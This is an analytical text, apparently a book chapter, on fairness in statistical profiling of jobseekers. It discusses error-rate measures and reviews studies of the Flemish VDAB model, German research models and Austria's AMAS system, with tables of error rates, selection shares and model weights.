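A mathematical measure counts every flag alike, but a flag's effect on the nurse depends on what the employment service does with it. She gains from being wrongly flagged if it leads to an early meeting with a caseworker who helps to get her diploma recognised, even though she would have found work without it. If the flag instead leads to a compulsory course in writing applications and closer checks on her job search, she loses time she could have spent applying. A person whom the model misses goes without help they wanted in the first case and avoids pressure they did not want in the second.

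*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore bases the choice of measure on how the score is used. If a screening test only leads to a second look, equal missed rates may matter most. If the result is detention, equal wrongly flagged rates matter, because each such error locks up someone who would not have offended. If a doctor reads the score and applies a single cut-off, the score must be calibrated to be usable. By the same reasoning, a service that offers flagged jobseekers a voluntary course should worry first about whom it misses, and one that obliges them to attend should worry about whom it wrongly flags. Where the score is only advice to a caseworker, as in Denmark and Sweden in 2019, the case for calibration is strongest.

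Van Landeghem and colleagues apply this distinction to minorities. They question whether a service should summon minority jobseekers to demanding compulsory training more often than others because employers discriminate against them. They are less troubled by offering the same people extra opportunities, which some might call positive discrimination. Chouldechova makes a similar distinction between uses of risk scores in criminal justice. The American federal courts have a tool that directs people with high scores towards support. Chouldechova's analysis of harm covers only cases where a high score brings a penalty.

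Many services can have both wanted and unwanted effects for the client. An early interview may offer help, but it may also be when a caseworker starts checking whether the client is applying for enough jobs. A flag the client wants can also harm someone else when places are scarce, because a person who would have found work anyway may take a place from someone who would not.

In Austria, the more harmful error for women was probably the failure to flag those who needed support. Achterhold and colleagues found that the AMAS model tended to place women wrongly in the group with good prospects, which had no priority for support. An auditor who checked only how often people were wrongly flagged could easily have concluded that the model favoured women.

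### The study of the Flemish model

The best-known measurement of these errors for jobseekers comes from Flanders. Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, examined how VDAB's model treated people of foreign origin, and whether it treated them worse than a simple rule would. They obtained the model's scores for all of the almost 289,000 new jobseekers who registered with VDAB in 2016, and records of what happened to them afterwards.

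The scores came from the January 2018 version of the model, a random forest. It used people's earlier unemployment, work experience, age, education, languages, preferred jobs and regions, and activity on their personal VDAB page, such as updating a CV. The model estimated each person's chance of starting a job within six months that would last at least 28 days, and flagged those who scored below the cut-off.

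Desiere and Struyven compared three ways of choosing whom to flag: a lottery, flagging everyone with a low level of education, and flagging everyone to whom the model gave less than a 45 per cent chance of work. Each flagged 33.8 per cent of jobseekers, so none could look better merely by flagging more or fewer people. They measured discrimination by dividing the rate at which people of foreign origin were wrongly flagged by the rate for people of Belgian origin. Struyven (2020) reports the results by origin in *The profiling system of the PES in Flanders using artificial intelligence*, a conference presentation of the study.

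| | Lottery | Low-skill rule | Model, 45% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified, Belgian origin | 51.5% | 59.4% | 65.4% |
| Correctly classified, foreign origin | 45.8% | 51.5% | 66.0% |
| Wrongly flagged rate, Belgian origin | 34.0% | 23.2% | 14.8% |
| Wrongly flagged rate, foreign origin | 34.1% | 42.9% | 38.9% |
| Ratio of wrongly flagged rates | 1.00 | 1.85 | 2.63 |
| Missed rate, Belgian origin (derived) | 66% | 62% | 58% |
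| Missed rate, foreign origin (derived) | 66% | 52% | 31% |

The missed rates follow from the other figures. A lottery flags about 34 per cent of people whether or not they later find work, so its accuracy in a group depends only on the share of members who find work. Accuracies of 51.5 and 45.8 per cent imply that about 55 per cent of jobseekers of Belgian origin and 37 per cent of those of foreign origin found a job in time. Each rule's missed rate can then be calculated from these shares, its accuracy and its wrongly flagged rate.

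The model is the most discriminatory of the three when judged by the ratio of the two groups' false-flag rates. A job-finder of foreign origin was 2.6 times as likely to get a false flag as one of Belgian origin, compared with 1.85 times under the low-skill rule. But the model wrongly flagged 39 per cent of job-finders of foreign origin, while the rule wrongly flagged 43 per cent. The ratio rose because the rate for job-finders of Belgian origin fell much further, from 23 to 15 per cent. If a flag is a burden, job-finders in both groups are better off with the model, and those of Belgian origin gain more.

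If a flag brings help, the relevant group is those who stayed unemployed, and for them the comparison is reversed. Among those of foreign origin, the low-skill rule missed about half and the model less than a third. Among those of Belgian origin, the model still missed 58 per cent. The model flagged about 58 per cent of all jobseekers of foreign origin and 27 per cent of those of Belgian origin, so a service that gave flagged people priority for support they wanted would shift support towards people of foreign origin.

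The published ratio of 2.6 covers only jobseekers who were wrongly flagged, not those the model missed. That makes sense if being flagged is a disadvantage. Struyven acknowledged in the presentation that the importance of discrimination depends on whether the service offers support or monitoring. VDAB uses the score to decide whom its caseworkers contact first, which for many jobseekers is probably closer to an offer than to a sanction. For them, the missed rates deserve at least as much attention as the published ratio.

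### Accuracy and discrimination at different cut-offs

Desiere and Struyven calculate the ratio of 2.6 at a cut-off of 45 per cent. In their abstract they link it to the model's maximum accuracy, but in the paper that maximum occurs at a cut-off of 52 per cent. The model classifies about 66 per cent of people correctly at either cut-off. The ratio is probably somewhat lower at 52 per cent, because it tends to fall as the cut-off rises.

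The ratio varies a good deal with the cut-off. At 30 per cent, it is 4.2. Few people score that low, and most of them are of foreign origin, so the model hardly ever wrongly flags people of Belgian origin who find work. A cut-off of 100 per cent flags everyone, so the ratio is 1. VDAB now gives top priority to people who score below 35 per cent, which lies between the cut-offs for which the study reports ratios of 4.2 and 2.6. The model has changed since 2018, so its present ratio could lie outside that range, but using a stricter cut-off than the one that gave 2.6 is more likely to have raised the ratio than lowered it.

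The difference between the two rates follows a different curve from their ratio. It is zero when the model flags nobody, grows as the cut-off rises, and returns to zero when the model flags everyone. At very low cut-offs, the ratio can therefore be at its worst while the difference is small. Wrongly flagged rates of 4 and 1 per cent have a ratio of 4, but the difference is only three people in every hundred job-finders. Rates of 39 and 15 per cent have a lower ratio, but the difference is 24 in every hundred. The model looks much worse than the low-skill rule on the ratio (2.63 against 1.85), but the two are fairly close on the difference (24 and 20 percentage points). The difference is the better measure for a service that wants to know how many more people are wrongly flagged.

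Desiere and Struyven found that the model could be more accurate than the low-skill rule at the same level of discrimination, or less discriminatory at the same accuracy. These results do not support Struyven's broader claim that the trade-off between accuracy and discrimination is inherent to any form of profiling. To lower the ratio from 2.63 to the rule's 1.85, VDAB would have to raise the cut-off and flag more than 33.8 per cent of jobseekers. It would then need more caseworkers or shorter meetings, but it would not have to return to the rule's lower accuracy.

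Within the model, a service that starts at a very low cut-off, where accuracy is low and the ratio is high, can improve both by raising the cut-off to 52 per cent. Above that, bringing the ratio closer to 1 reduces accuracy. If the service flagged everyone, about 49 per cent of its classifications would be correct, slightly worse than the lottery.

Elzayn and Goldin also give a theoretical reason to doubt that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is "inherent", since the two improve together overall in their calculation. A trade-off does arise when a service keeps its model fixed and changes its decisions to equalise one measure of fairness. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments on standard datasets, many such corrections mostly exchanged one kind of unfairness for another, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase total unfairness. This trade-off does not apply to the low-skill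 rule, because it is a worse predictor and replacing it can improve both accuracy and fairness.

### Whether the gap shows discrimination

Struyven presented the ratio of wrongly flagged rates as independent of existing inequalities in the historical data. This is true in the sense that the ratio compares only people who found work, but the base rate still enters the formula for the wrongly flagged rate. About 63 per cent of jobseekers of foreign origin stayed unemployed, compared with 45 per cent of those of Belgian origin. If flags had been equally reliable and missed rates equal in both groups, this difference alone would have produced a ratio of about 2.1. One would therefore expect any reasonably accurate procedure applied to these two groups to produce most of the gap that Desiere and Struyven measured.

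Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, make this objection to error rates in general. They define discrimination as applying different standards to people with the same risk, which happens at the cut-off. Error rates also count people far from the cut-off, so they depend on how risk is spread within each group. A group can have a high wrongly flagged rate because the service applied a stricter standard to it or because more of its members are at high risk, and the rate does not show which. Error rates can differ even between groups with the same base rate. If everyone in one group has a 50 per cent chance of finding work, a cut-off that flags people with a chance below 40 per cent flags none of them. If half of another group have a 70 per cent chance and half a 30 per cent chance, the same cut-off wrongly flags 30 per cent of those who find work.

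Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further and argues that equal rates of wrongful flagging across groups do not measure any aspect of fairness. If that is right, services need not choose between equal error rates and calibration, because only calibration is worth having. Elzayn and Goldin take the opposing view seriously. A common principle of justice holds that a service should treat people alike if they are alike in the respect that matters. Two people who both found work within six months are alike in the outcome that the model is meant to predict.

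The difficulty with that defence is that nobody knows at registration who will find work. A service can only base equal treatment on what it knows at that point, so two people with the same recorded history and the same risk have a stronger claim to be treated alike than two people who both later find work. Even so, the errors were unequal, and four in ten job-finders of foreign origin got a flag they did not need. If the flag had meant a compulsory course, the service would have had to justify that burden even if the model had made no avoidable mistake.

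A high wrongly flagged rate could also mean that the model has less information about one group, for example because work histories from abroad are missing. The Flemish figures show little sign of this at the 45 per cent cut-off, where the model separated people who stayed unemployed from those who found work about equally well in both groups. Among people of Belgian origin, it flagged 42 per cent of those who stayed unemployed and 15 per cent of those who found work, a difference of 27 percentage points. Among people of foreign origin, it flagged 69 and 39 per cent, a difference of 30 points. Corbett-Davies and Goel found something similar in the COMPAS data, where a model they fitted was slightly better at ranking black defendants by risk than white defendants, even though it wrongly flagged far more black defendants.

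The Flemish figures also give no sign that the model overestimated the risk for people of foreign origin. Of those it flagged, about 75 per cent stayed unemployed, compared with 70 per cent of the flagged people of Belgian origin. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a calibrated model would produce a difference in the same direction if the flagged people of foreign origin had lower predicted chances of work on average. A direct test would check whether people in the two groups with the same score, say a 40 per cent chance of work, found jobs equally often.

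Even a model that passed this test could discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse loans to black applicants and so scores everyone by neighbourhood alone. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank turns away creditworthy black applicants who live in poorer areas. An employment service could do the same by accident. Suppose that, in the earlier example, it ignored individual information about group B and gave every member the group's average 40 per cent chance of finding work. The scores would still be calibrated. A cut-off of 45 per cent would wrongly flag every job-finder in the group, while a cut-off of 35 per cent would flag no one. At the lower cut-off, an auditor might mistake the drop in the wrongly flagged rate from 56 per cent to zero for progress, although the service would miss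 everyone in the group who needed help.

A fair assessment has to examine the information used to produce the score as well as its errors. Removing origin from the Flemish model would not be enough, because language and other proxies carry part of the same information. The outcome data also need checking. If people of foreign origin more often take informal work or other jobs missing from the registers, both the scores and the error rates will be wrong in a way that none of the three measures can detect. Employer prejudice raises a different problem. A jobseeker whom employers reject because of a foreign name is less likely to find work within six months, so a high risk score is accurate. The service must still decide whether to respond with more help or more demands.

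## Cut-offs, modelling choices and capacity in German data

VDAB used a single model, so Desiere and Struyven could vary only its cut-off. Researchers in Germany have built many models from the same records. They found that two models with almost the same accuracy can pick different people, and that whether migrants get more or less support than Germans can depend on the rule for choosing people from the ranking. These are research models, and according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, the German employment agency still relies on its caseworkers' judgement. The results therefore show what might happen if the agency adopted such a system.

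### Sixteen models from one set of records

Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*, used a 2 per cent sample of German labour market records, which leave out civil servants and the self-employed. The data cover 303,724 people who became unemployed between 2010 and 2016, with 643,690 spells of unemployment in total. Of these people, 26 per cent had at least one spell of more than twelve months. Under German rules, a training course or up to six weeks of illness does not interrupt a spell. David's sixteen months of sick leave would interrupt his, so he would count as having two short spells.

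The models used 157 variables, including age, education, past jobs, wages and earlier benefit claims. The researchers compared four methods: ordinary logistic regression, penalised logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting. Penalised regression shrinks the weights of variables that add little, while gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. They trained each method with and without sex and nationality as variables, and on either all the earlier years or only the most recent one. This produced sixteen models for each of two test years, 2015 and 2016.

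Kern and colleagues then applied three selection rules to every model. The first two select the 10 per cent and the 25 per cent of jobseekers with the highest risk scores. The third selects the middle 50 per cent, an idea taken from the Austrian plan to concentrate support on people with middling prospects. The researchers treated selection as access to support, so they worried most about people who needed help and weren't selected.

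### Accuracy overall and by group

These are Kern and colleagues' results for 2016, from models trained on data from all earlier years, excluding sex and nationality. The ranking column shows how often the model gives a person who stayed unemployed a higher risk score than a person who did not.

| Model | Correct ranking | Top 10%: flagged who stayed unemployed | Top 10%: missed rate | Top 25%: flagged who stayed unemployed | Top 25%: missed rate |
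|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 70.0% | 32.8% | 74.4% | 24.6% | 52.1% |
| Penalised regression | 76.0% | 35.1% | 72.6% | 29.0% | 43.5% |
| Random forest | 76.4% | 36.7% | 71.4% | 29.0% | 43.4% |
| Gradient boosting | 77.0% | 37.4% | 70.9% | 29.6% | 42.4% |

Ordinary logistic regression is clearly the weakest of the four models, and the other three perform similarly. If the service flags only the top 10 per cent, even the best model misses seven in ten of the people who stay unemployed. Flagging the top 25 per cent lowers that share to 42 per cent, but seven in ten of those flagged leave unemployment within a year.

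In both test years, the models were about as accurate for women as for jobseekers overall, less accurate for non-Germans, and even less accurate for non-German men. Logistic regression lost the most accuracy for the two non-German groups, especially at the 25 per cent cut-off.

One likely reason is that the population changed faster than the training data. The share of non-Germans among new spells rose from 7 per cent in 2010 to 21 per cent in 2016, according to the group sizes in the 2021 preprint of the study. Many of the newcomers, presumably including some refugees, would have had little or no work history in German registers. The researchers replaced missing values with the median and added a variable to show which values had been missing. This keeps such people in the data but does not supply their work history.

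Nobody knows whether German caseworkers do better or worse for these groups, because the records do not include their assessments. Kern and colleagues expect a model to be more accurate than caseworkers and cite the Swedish and Swiss comparisons, although the Swedish one found little difference overall.

### How the selection rule changes who gets support

The gaps and group sizes in the 2021 preprint are enough to calculate what share of each group the gradient boosting model would have selected in 2016. The model did not use sex or nationality. The data record nationality but not place of birth, so an immigrant with a German passport counts as German.

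| Group | Stayed unemployed over 12 months | Selected: top 10% | Selected: top 25% | Selected: middle 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 12% | 9% | 22% | 51% |
| Women | 13% | 12% | 29% | 48% |
| Germans | 13% | 11% | 27% | 45% |
| Non-Germans | 11% | 5% | 15% | 68% |
| Non-German men | 9% | 3% | 10% | 72% |
| Non-German women | 15% | 9% | 25% | 62% |

A service that selected the top 25 per cent would support 15 per cent of non-Germans and 27 per cent of Germans. If it used the same model and scores but selected the middle half instead, the share supported would be 23 percentage points higher among non-Germans than among Germans.

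However, the middle rule is an odd way to help migrants, because it excludes the quarter of jobseekers with the highest risk, including the non-Germans in that group. That quarter contains 58 per cent of everyone who stays unemployed. The rule makes sense only if support does more for people with middling prospects, which a risk score cannot measure. Kern and colleagues also warn against treating more places for non-Germans as a benefit in itself, because some programmes lead to insecure jobs and some are compulsory.

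Both high-risk rules exaggerate a small real difference. Non-Germans were 2 percentage points less likely than Germans to stay unemployed, but 6 points less likely to be in the top 10 per cent by predicted risk and 12 points less likely to be in the top 25 per cent. Kern and colleagues conclude that the stricter rule reflects the true difference best, but this depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. Non-Germans were about 83 per cent as likely as Germans to stay unemployed, but 56 per cent as likely to be in the top 25 per cent and 47 per cent as likely to be in the top 10 per cent. By this ratio, the stricter rule is further from the true difference, as with the strict cut-offs in the Flemish study.

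Calibrated scores could also produce this exaggeration. When they are based on little individual information, they stay close to the group's average, so few reach a high cut-off. Non-Germans' scores cluster in the middle, as one would expect if the registers contain less about them.

Kern and colleagues found that, among people who stayed unemployed, the high-risk rules missed non-Germans more often than Germans. If flags were equally reliable in both groups, the gradient boosting model would have missed an estimated 59 per cent of these non-Germans and 39 per cent of these Germans at the 25 per cent cut-off. The gap would be wider if flags were less reliable for non-Germans.

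Long-term unemployment among non-Germans also differed by sex. Non-German women had the highest rate in the table, at 15 per cent, and non-German men had the lowest. Yet the model put only 9 per cent of the women in the top tenth. Auditors who looked only at nationality would see a group with slightly less need than average, and could overlook the women in it.

Education accounts for part of these gaps. Among jobseekers with a high school diploma, the difference between Germans and non-Germans in the top 25 per cent shrinks from 12 points to 7, and the difference between women and men almost disappears. The advantage of non-Germans under the middle rule falls only from 23 points to 19.

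Logistic regression gave a very different result at the 25 per cent cut-off. It selected non-Germans and Germans at almost the same rate, with a gap of 1 point in favour of non-Germans. An auditor who checked only for statistical parity would choose this model. However, it was the least accurate overall and lost the most accuracy for non-Germans, selecting more of them but often the wrong ones.

Kern and colleagues suggest aiming for accurate predictions in every group and addressing existing disadvantage when the service allocates support, rather than forcing a model to select equal shares of each group. German law requires employment support to improve women's position in the labour market, so a service may have good reason to give a group more support than its risk scores alone would justify.

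They also tested whether similar people get similar treatment. For each jobseeker, they found the five others with the most similar characteristics. They then calculated

consistency = 1 − average of |own result − average result of the five|

where the result is 1 for people the rule selects and 0 for everyone else. Gradient boosting scored 0.93 for the top 10 per cent, 0.89 for the top 25 and 0.77 for the middle half, and the researchers concluded that the middle rule treats similar people less alike. Much of the drop is simple arithmetic. A lottery that selected the same numbers would score 0.82, 0.63 and 0.50, because two people are more likely to get different results when half are selected than when a tenth are.

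### Similar accuracy, different people

*The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling* (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2023) uses the same records to compare the lists of people that the four methods flag. It measures overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of people on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of equal length with a similarity of J share a fraction 2J / (1 + J) of their members.

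The random forest and gradient boosting were the most alike, with a similarity of 0.65 for the top 10 per cent, which means their lists shared about 79 per cent of their members. If a service switched from one method to the other, about one in five flagged people would be replaced. That is 1,900 spells in the 2016 sample, or about 95,000 a year nationwide. Accuracy would improve by less than one percentage point.

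The lists produced by the two forms of regression shared only about 70 per cent of their members at either cut-off. Some of that disagreement is error, since ordinary regression is clearly less accurate. The difference between the random forest and gradient boosting lists is harder to dismiss as error, because neither list is obviously better.

Two equally accurate models can flag different people because both miss most of those who stay unemployed. If a model flags 9,000 people and 3,300 of them stay unemployed, it misses more than 8,000 others who also do. A second model can find a different 3,300. The closer both models came to perfect prediction, the less their lists could differ.

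Age was the most important variable for the random forest and gradient boosting, while the regressions relied more on past benefits and job searches. In the top 10 per cent, penalised regression picked younger people with lower past earnings than the tree-based methods did. Gradient boosting picked people with longer work records than the random forest did. Ana, who is 53 and has worked most of her life, would probably have a better chance of being picked with gradient boosting. A 30-year-old with low pay and several benefit claims would probably have a better chance with penalised regression.

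Bach and colleagues conclude that a model leaves more to human discretion than its reputation for objectivity suggests, and they call on agencies to document the alternatives they tried. That is reasonable, although a caseworker's judgement may vary just as much. Still, the result weakens one common defence of profiling. A service that tells Ana she missed the list because her risk was too low should be able to explain why it chose that method over an equally good one that would have ranked her higher.

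This freedom of choice could also help a service treat groups more equally. In the 2021 preprint, at the 25 per cent cut-off, gradient boosting was 12 points less likely to flag non-Germans than Germans. With penalised regression the gap was 9 points, and the missed rate was only 1 point higher. Training gradient boosting on 2015 alone reduced its gap to 8 points, with a similarly small rise in the missed rate. The researchers had thought that recent records might contain less discrimination for a model to learn. But the same change slightly widened the gap for penalised regression, and across all the models it made little difference. A service would have to test each version on its own clients, since there is no general rule for which will be fairer.

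### More interviews or better predictions

Longer lists reduce both problems. With a cut-off of 25 per cent instead of 10, the random forest and gradient boosting lists share 90 per cent of their members instead of 79, and both models miss far fewer people. But each extra person takes up a caseworker's time, and the service could spend the same money on a better model. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* examines when a service should lengthen its list and when it should improve its model.

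The study describes the problem with three quantities. The first, β, is the share of jobseekers the service regards as worst-off, for example the 15 per cent who will be unemployed longest. The second, α, is its capacity, the share it can screen, meaning that a caseworker takes a closer look at them. The third is R², the measure of predictive power used in the Swedish study. The value of the system, V, is the share of the worst-off that the service screens:

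V = P(screened | among the worst-off)

This is 100 per cent minus the missed rate. People screened unnecessarily do not count against the system. The researchers then compare the two ways of raising V:

prediction-access ratio = gain in V from screening more people / gain in V from better prediction

If outcomes and errors are normally distributed, the study's formula implies that a service screening 15 per cent of jobseekers, using a model with an R² of 0.15, would find 32 per cent of the worst-off 15 per cent. Screening 25 per cent of jobseekers would increase this share to 47 per cent, while raising R² to 0.25 instead would increase it to only 38 per cent. The gain from extra screening is about 2.3 times the gain from the better model, so hiring more caseworkers is better value unless it costs more than about 2.3 times as much as improving the model.

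Under the same assumptions, the researchers proved that a small increase in capacity does at least as much good as an equal increase in R² when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the service can screen no more people than there are worst-off. Better prediction matters most when predictions are either very poor or nearly perfect. A service that chooses people almost at random gains a great deal from its first usable model, while one with nearly perfect predictions and enough capacity can improve only by correcting the remaining errors.

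Real unemployment does not follow a normal distribution, so the researchers tested the result on German records of 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 spells that began between 2010 and 2015. They trained a gradient boosting model to predict the length of each spell in days, capped at 24 months. They used data from 2010 and 2011 for training and from 2015 for testing, leaving a gap because a service cannot know whether a spell will last a year until the year is over. Kern and colleagues had trained on spells right up to the test year, which a real service could not have done. Adding the gap seems to have made little difference. The new model placed 28 per cent of the long-term unemployed in roughly the top 10 per cent of scores and 56 per cent in the top 25 per cent, almost the same as the earlier model's results.

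The model had an R² of 0.15. Extra screening capacity was again usually worth more than better prediction, especially for services that could screen very few people. To find at least three quarters of the worst-off, a service would need to screen a share of jobseekers about 25 percentage points larger than the worst-off group's share. Under the German definition of long-term unemployment, that group makes up 15 per cent of jobseekers, so the service would need to screen about 40 per cent.

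The comparison between a 0.1 rise in R² and a 10-point rise in capacity is somewhat artificial, because neither has a fixed price. Ten per cent of Germany's new unemployment spells is more than 400,000 a year, which would require many caseworkers. But raising R² from 0.15 to 0.25 may be impossible, however much is spent. Mueller and Spinnewijn reached only 0.136 for their six-month outcome with much richer Swedish data. The practical case for raising capacity is therefore probably stronger than the ratio suggests, provided that screening does people no harm, as the calculation assumes.

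The researchers also tried a single decision tree with at most four questions on any path. Its R² was about 5 points lower, and it found 1 to 8 per cent less of the worst-off group, depending on capacity. The tree fits on one sheet of paper, and a caseworker could explain it to a client. A service could make up for the lost accuracy by screening some more people, and the researchers calculated how many.

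### What helping the worst-off means for equality between groups

A service that follows this approach tries to find the people who will be unemployed longest, whatever their group. It has no reason to select equal shares of Germans and non-Germans, or to miss them equally often. Extra capacity still helps both groups, because extending a ranked list adds people without removing anyone.

The gap between the groups can still grow as more people are flagged. Assuming again that flags are equally reliable for both groups, the gradient boosting model of Kern and colleagues would miss about 82 per cent of non-Germans who stay unemployed and 68 per cent of Germans who do when it flags the top 10 per cent. At 25 per cent, the rates fall to about 59 and 39 per cent. Many more non-Germans get help, but the gap widens from 14 to 20 percentage points. A service that refused to extend the list for that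 reason would keep the gap smaller by leaving more non-Germans without help. It would do better to extend the list and look for ways to find the non-Germans it still misses.

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) examines which data would help a service find more people. It divides German records into five groups: personal characteristics and place of residence, status in the six weeks before unemployment, the last job, the full employment history, and past dealings with the employment agency, such as benefits and programmes. The researchers added one group at a time, starting with the most useful. Past dealings with the agency provided most of the improvement, so a simple rule based on earlier unemployment might do nearly as well as a model with all the data.

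The best way to spend a budget depends on what each kind of data costs, which the researchers did not know. For illustration, they assumed that adding one kind of data costs as much as screening another 5 per cent of jobseekers. Under that assumption, a service starting from nothing should first buy the most useful data, so that it does not choose jobseekers at random, and spend most of the rest on screening capacity.

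This advice also depends on how the service defines success. The German example counts everyone unemployed for more than a year equally, whether for thirteen months or five years. In the same paper's study of cash payments in Ethiopia, extra capacity was worth more than extra data when the researchers counted how many poor households a programme reached. When they gave more weight to the poorest households, data became worth more across much of the range. An employment service that cared most about the longest spells of unemployment might likewise find better prediction more valuable than the German results suggest.

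The value of each kind of data is also averaged over all jobseekers, which can be misleading for small groups. The agency has had no past dealings with new arrivals in Germany, school leavers, or people registering for the first time after years of caring for relatives. A short interview about qualifications and work abroad might add almost nothing to the model's overall accuracy, yet it could supply most of what the service needs to know about the nurse. The researchers point out that their method could test interviews and questionnaires once such data exist. The test would have to report the gain for each group separately to be useful for fairness.

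## Sex, origin and care duties as predictors

When a service knows little about someone's work history, its prediction has to rely more on traits such as age, sex and citizenship. Equality law restricts unequal treatment based on protected characteristics, including sex, ethnic origin, age and disability. AMAS, the Austrian model, used several of these openly, and its developers published how much each one counted. Women lost points for their sex and lost more if they had care duties, while men lost none for care duties. The publication started a dispute about whether a model discriminates if it accurately describes an unequal labour market.

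### How AMAS calculated a chance of work

AMAS scores estimated the chance of finding work, so a low score meant a high risk of remaining unemployed. In the data protection case over the system, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), listed the model's inputs: age group, sex, citizenship group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, previous career, regional labour market and time since registration. The model did not use motivation, addiction, debts or housing.

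The categories were broad. Holl and colleagues describe three citizenship groups (Austria, the rest of the EU, all other countries), two occupational groups (production and services) and three levels of education. The highest level included both school leavers with a university entrance diploma and people with doctorates. "Previous career" combined four facts about the past four years: whether the person had spent at least 75 per cent of the time in unsubsidised work, in how many of the years they had registered as unemployed, whether any spell had lasted 180 days, and what kind of programme they had attended.

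The developers fitted 96 versions of the model, one for each combination of two outcome tests, four kinds of client record and twelve points in time between registration and the 48th month. The short-term test required 90 days' work in seven months, and the long-term test required 180 days in 24 months. Days in different jobs counted towards the total in both tests. The Austrian employment service, AMS (2019), told the digital rights group epicenter.works that part-time work counted if it carried full social insurance.

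Holl and colleagues published one equation in full. It estimates the chance that a newly registered person with a complete four-year record will pass the short-term test. The model starts from a base value of 0.10, adds the weights that apply to the person and converts the total, z, into a probability with the same formula as in Ana's example.

With no weights added, the score is 52 per cent for an Austrian man under 30 who has only compulsory schooling, a service occupation, good health, steady past work and no earlier registration, and who lives in a region with a favourable labour market. The table shows how the weights for personal characteristics would change the score of a similar man whose chance was 67 per cent.

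| Characteristic | Weight | A 67% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 64% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 − 0.15 | 60% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 64% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 50% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 70% |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 | 65.9% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 51% |

For the woman, the calculation starts from z = ln(0.67 / 0.33) = 0.71. Subtracting 0.14 for her sex leaves 0.57, which the formula converts into 64 per cent. The cut-off for the group with good prospects was 66 per cent, so her sex alone moves her out of that group.

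Work history counted for more than any of these traits. Working less than 75 per cent of the time subtracted 0.74 and a long earlier spell of unemployment subtracted 0.80, while registering in at least three of the past four years added 1.98. Seasonal workers explain this increase, because they register every year and soon return to work. Bruno, who alternates between summer and winter jobs, would score about 79 per cent if he otherwise resembled the reference man. The model would therefore rate his prospects as good, although his next job lasts only 80 days, which is too short to pass the test.

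### What each group was to receive

The fullest account of the plans is AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to Austria's ombud for equal treatment.

| Group | Chance of work | Counselling | Programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 66% on the short-term test | Light, at the service desk | No longer courses |
| B | Everyone else | More intensive, from the service's own advisers | Full range |
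| C | Below 25% on the long-term test | Choice of the service's advisers or an outside provider with at least twice the intensity | Most programmes, with limits on some of the costliest |

AMS wanted to keep group A out of longer courses because these would delay their return to work. Everyone would still get job offers, and some hiring subsidies would rise as a person's chances fell. A few fixed rules overrode the score. People under 18 always went into group B, nobody under 25 could fall into group C, and anyone with a firm job offer went into group A.

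According to the letter, AMAS limits group C's access only to certain expensive programmes, such as job-creation projects and intensive training for skilled trades. For these, an adviser or outside provider must judge that the programme would succeed. Some descriptions of AMAS wrongly state that group C would get no support measures from the service, perhaps because outside providers were to do much of the counselling. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported in its coverage of a 2025 court ruling that group C had access to 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, but not to expensive specialised training. Group C's loss was therefore limited, but if that figure counts types of programme, the excluded ones could still account for a good part of the budget.

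In April 2019 AMS had sorted its clients but had not yet treated anyone differently as a result, and the rules for programmes had not been settled. The system never became compulsory for advisers.

Among newly registered people with complete records, 39 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women fell into group A, and 3 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women into group C. The weight for sex can explain only part of the gap in group A. It lowers a woman's score by about three points near the 66 per cent cut-off, so it could explain the whole gap only if nearly one woman in five scored just below that cut-off. Care duties, service occupations and differences in work history probably explain most of the rest.

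The risk of falling into group C depended far more on time since registration and on missing records than on sex, origin or care duties. Among people with complete records, the share in group C rose from 4 per cent at registration to 45 per cent after a year. Among people in Vienna with fragmented work histories, it was already 29 per cent at registration.

### The argument that AMAS discriminates

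The argument against the model has four premises:

1. A woman gets a lower score than a man whose other recorded traits are the same.
2. The difference comes from past hiring, which includes employers' prejudice.
3. The score affects the support she gets.
4. The resulting treatment is worse for her, and the service has no sufficient reason for it.

If all four are true, the service adds its own disadvantage to the one employers have already caused. The subtitle of *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, *How Austerity Politics Are Made Effective*, indicates that critics saw the system as a tool of austerity. They feared it would amplify labour-market inequality as well as reproduce it.

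AMS accepted that women usually got lower scores, but denied that the deduction was automatic. Women who had been unemployed for a long time got a bonus, because the records showed that they were more likely to find work than comparable men. The ombud had also asked why the reference person was a young Austrian man. AMS correctly replied that this choice does not affect anyone's score. If the reference were an older woman, young men would get bonuses instead of women getting deductions.

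AMS also conceded that the model reproduces prejudice in the labour market, but argued that leaving out the affected traits would distort the results. Its example was a 52-year-old graduate who lost his job after an illness and can no longer practise his profession. Without data on his age and health, the model would rate his prospects as excellent, and he would hardly feel taken seriously. This is a good argument for recording age and health, but it does not settle how the service should use the score.

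*Bias does not equal bias*, which uses AMAS as its case study, distinguishes measurement errors caused by social inequality from those caused by a faulty concept. The weight of −0.14 could correctly estimate an unjust difference, but it is not a measure of prejudice, because it also reflects factors the model does not record, such as the hours a person wants to work or how far they can travel. The rule for care duties is more doubtful as a measurement. AMS reported that such duties affected employment only among unemployed women, but gave no figures. If few fathers had care duties on record, there may have been too little data to show an effect. A single father whose duties do limit his search would then get too high a score and too little support.

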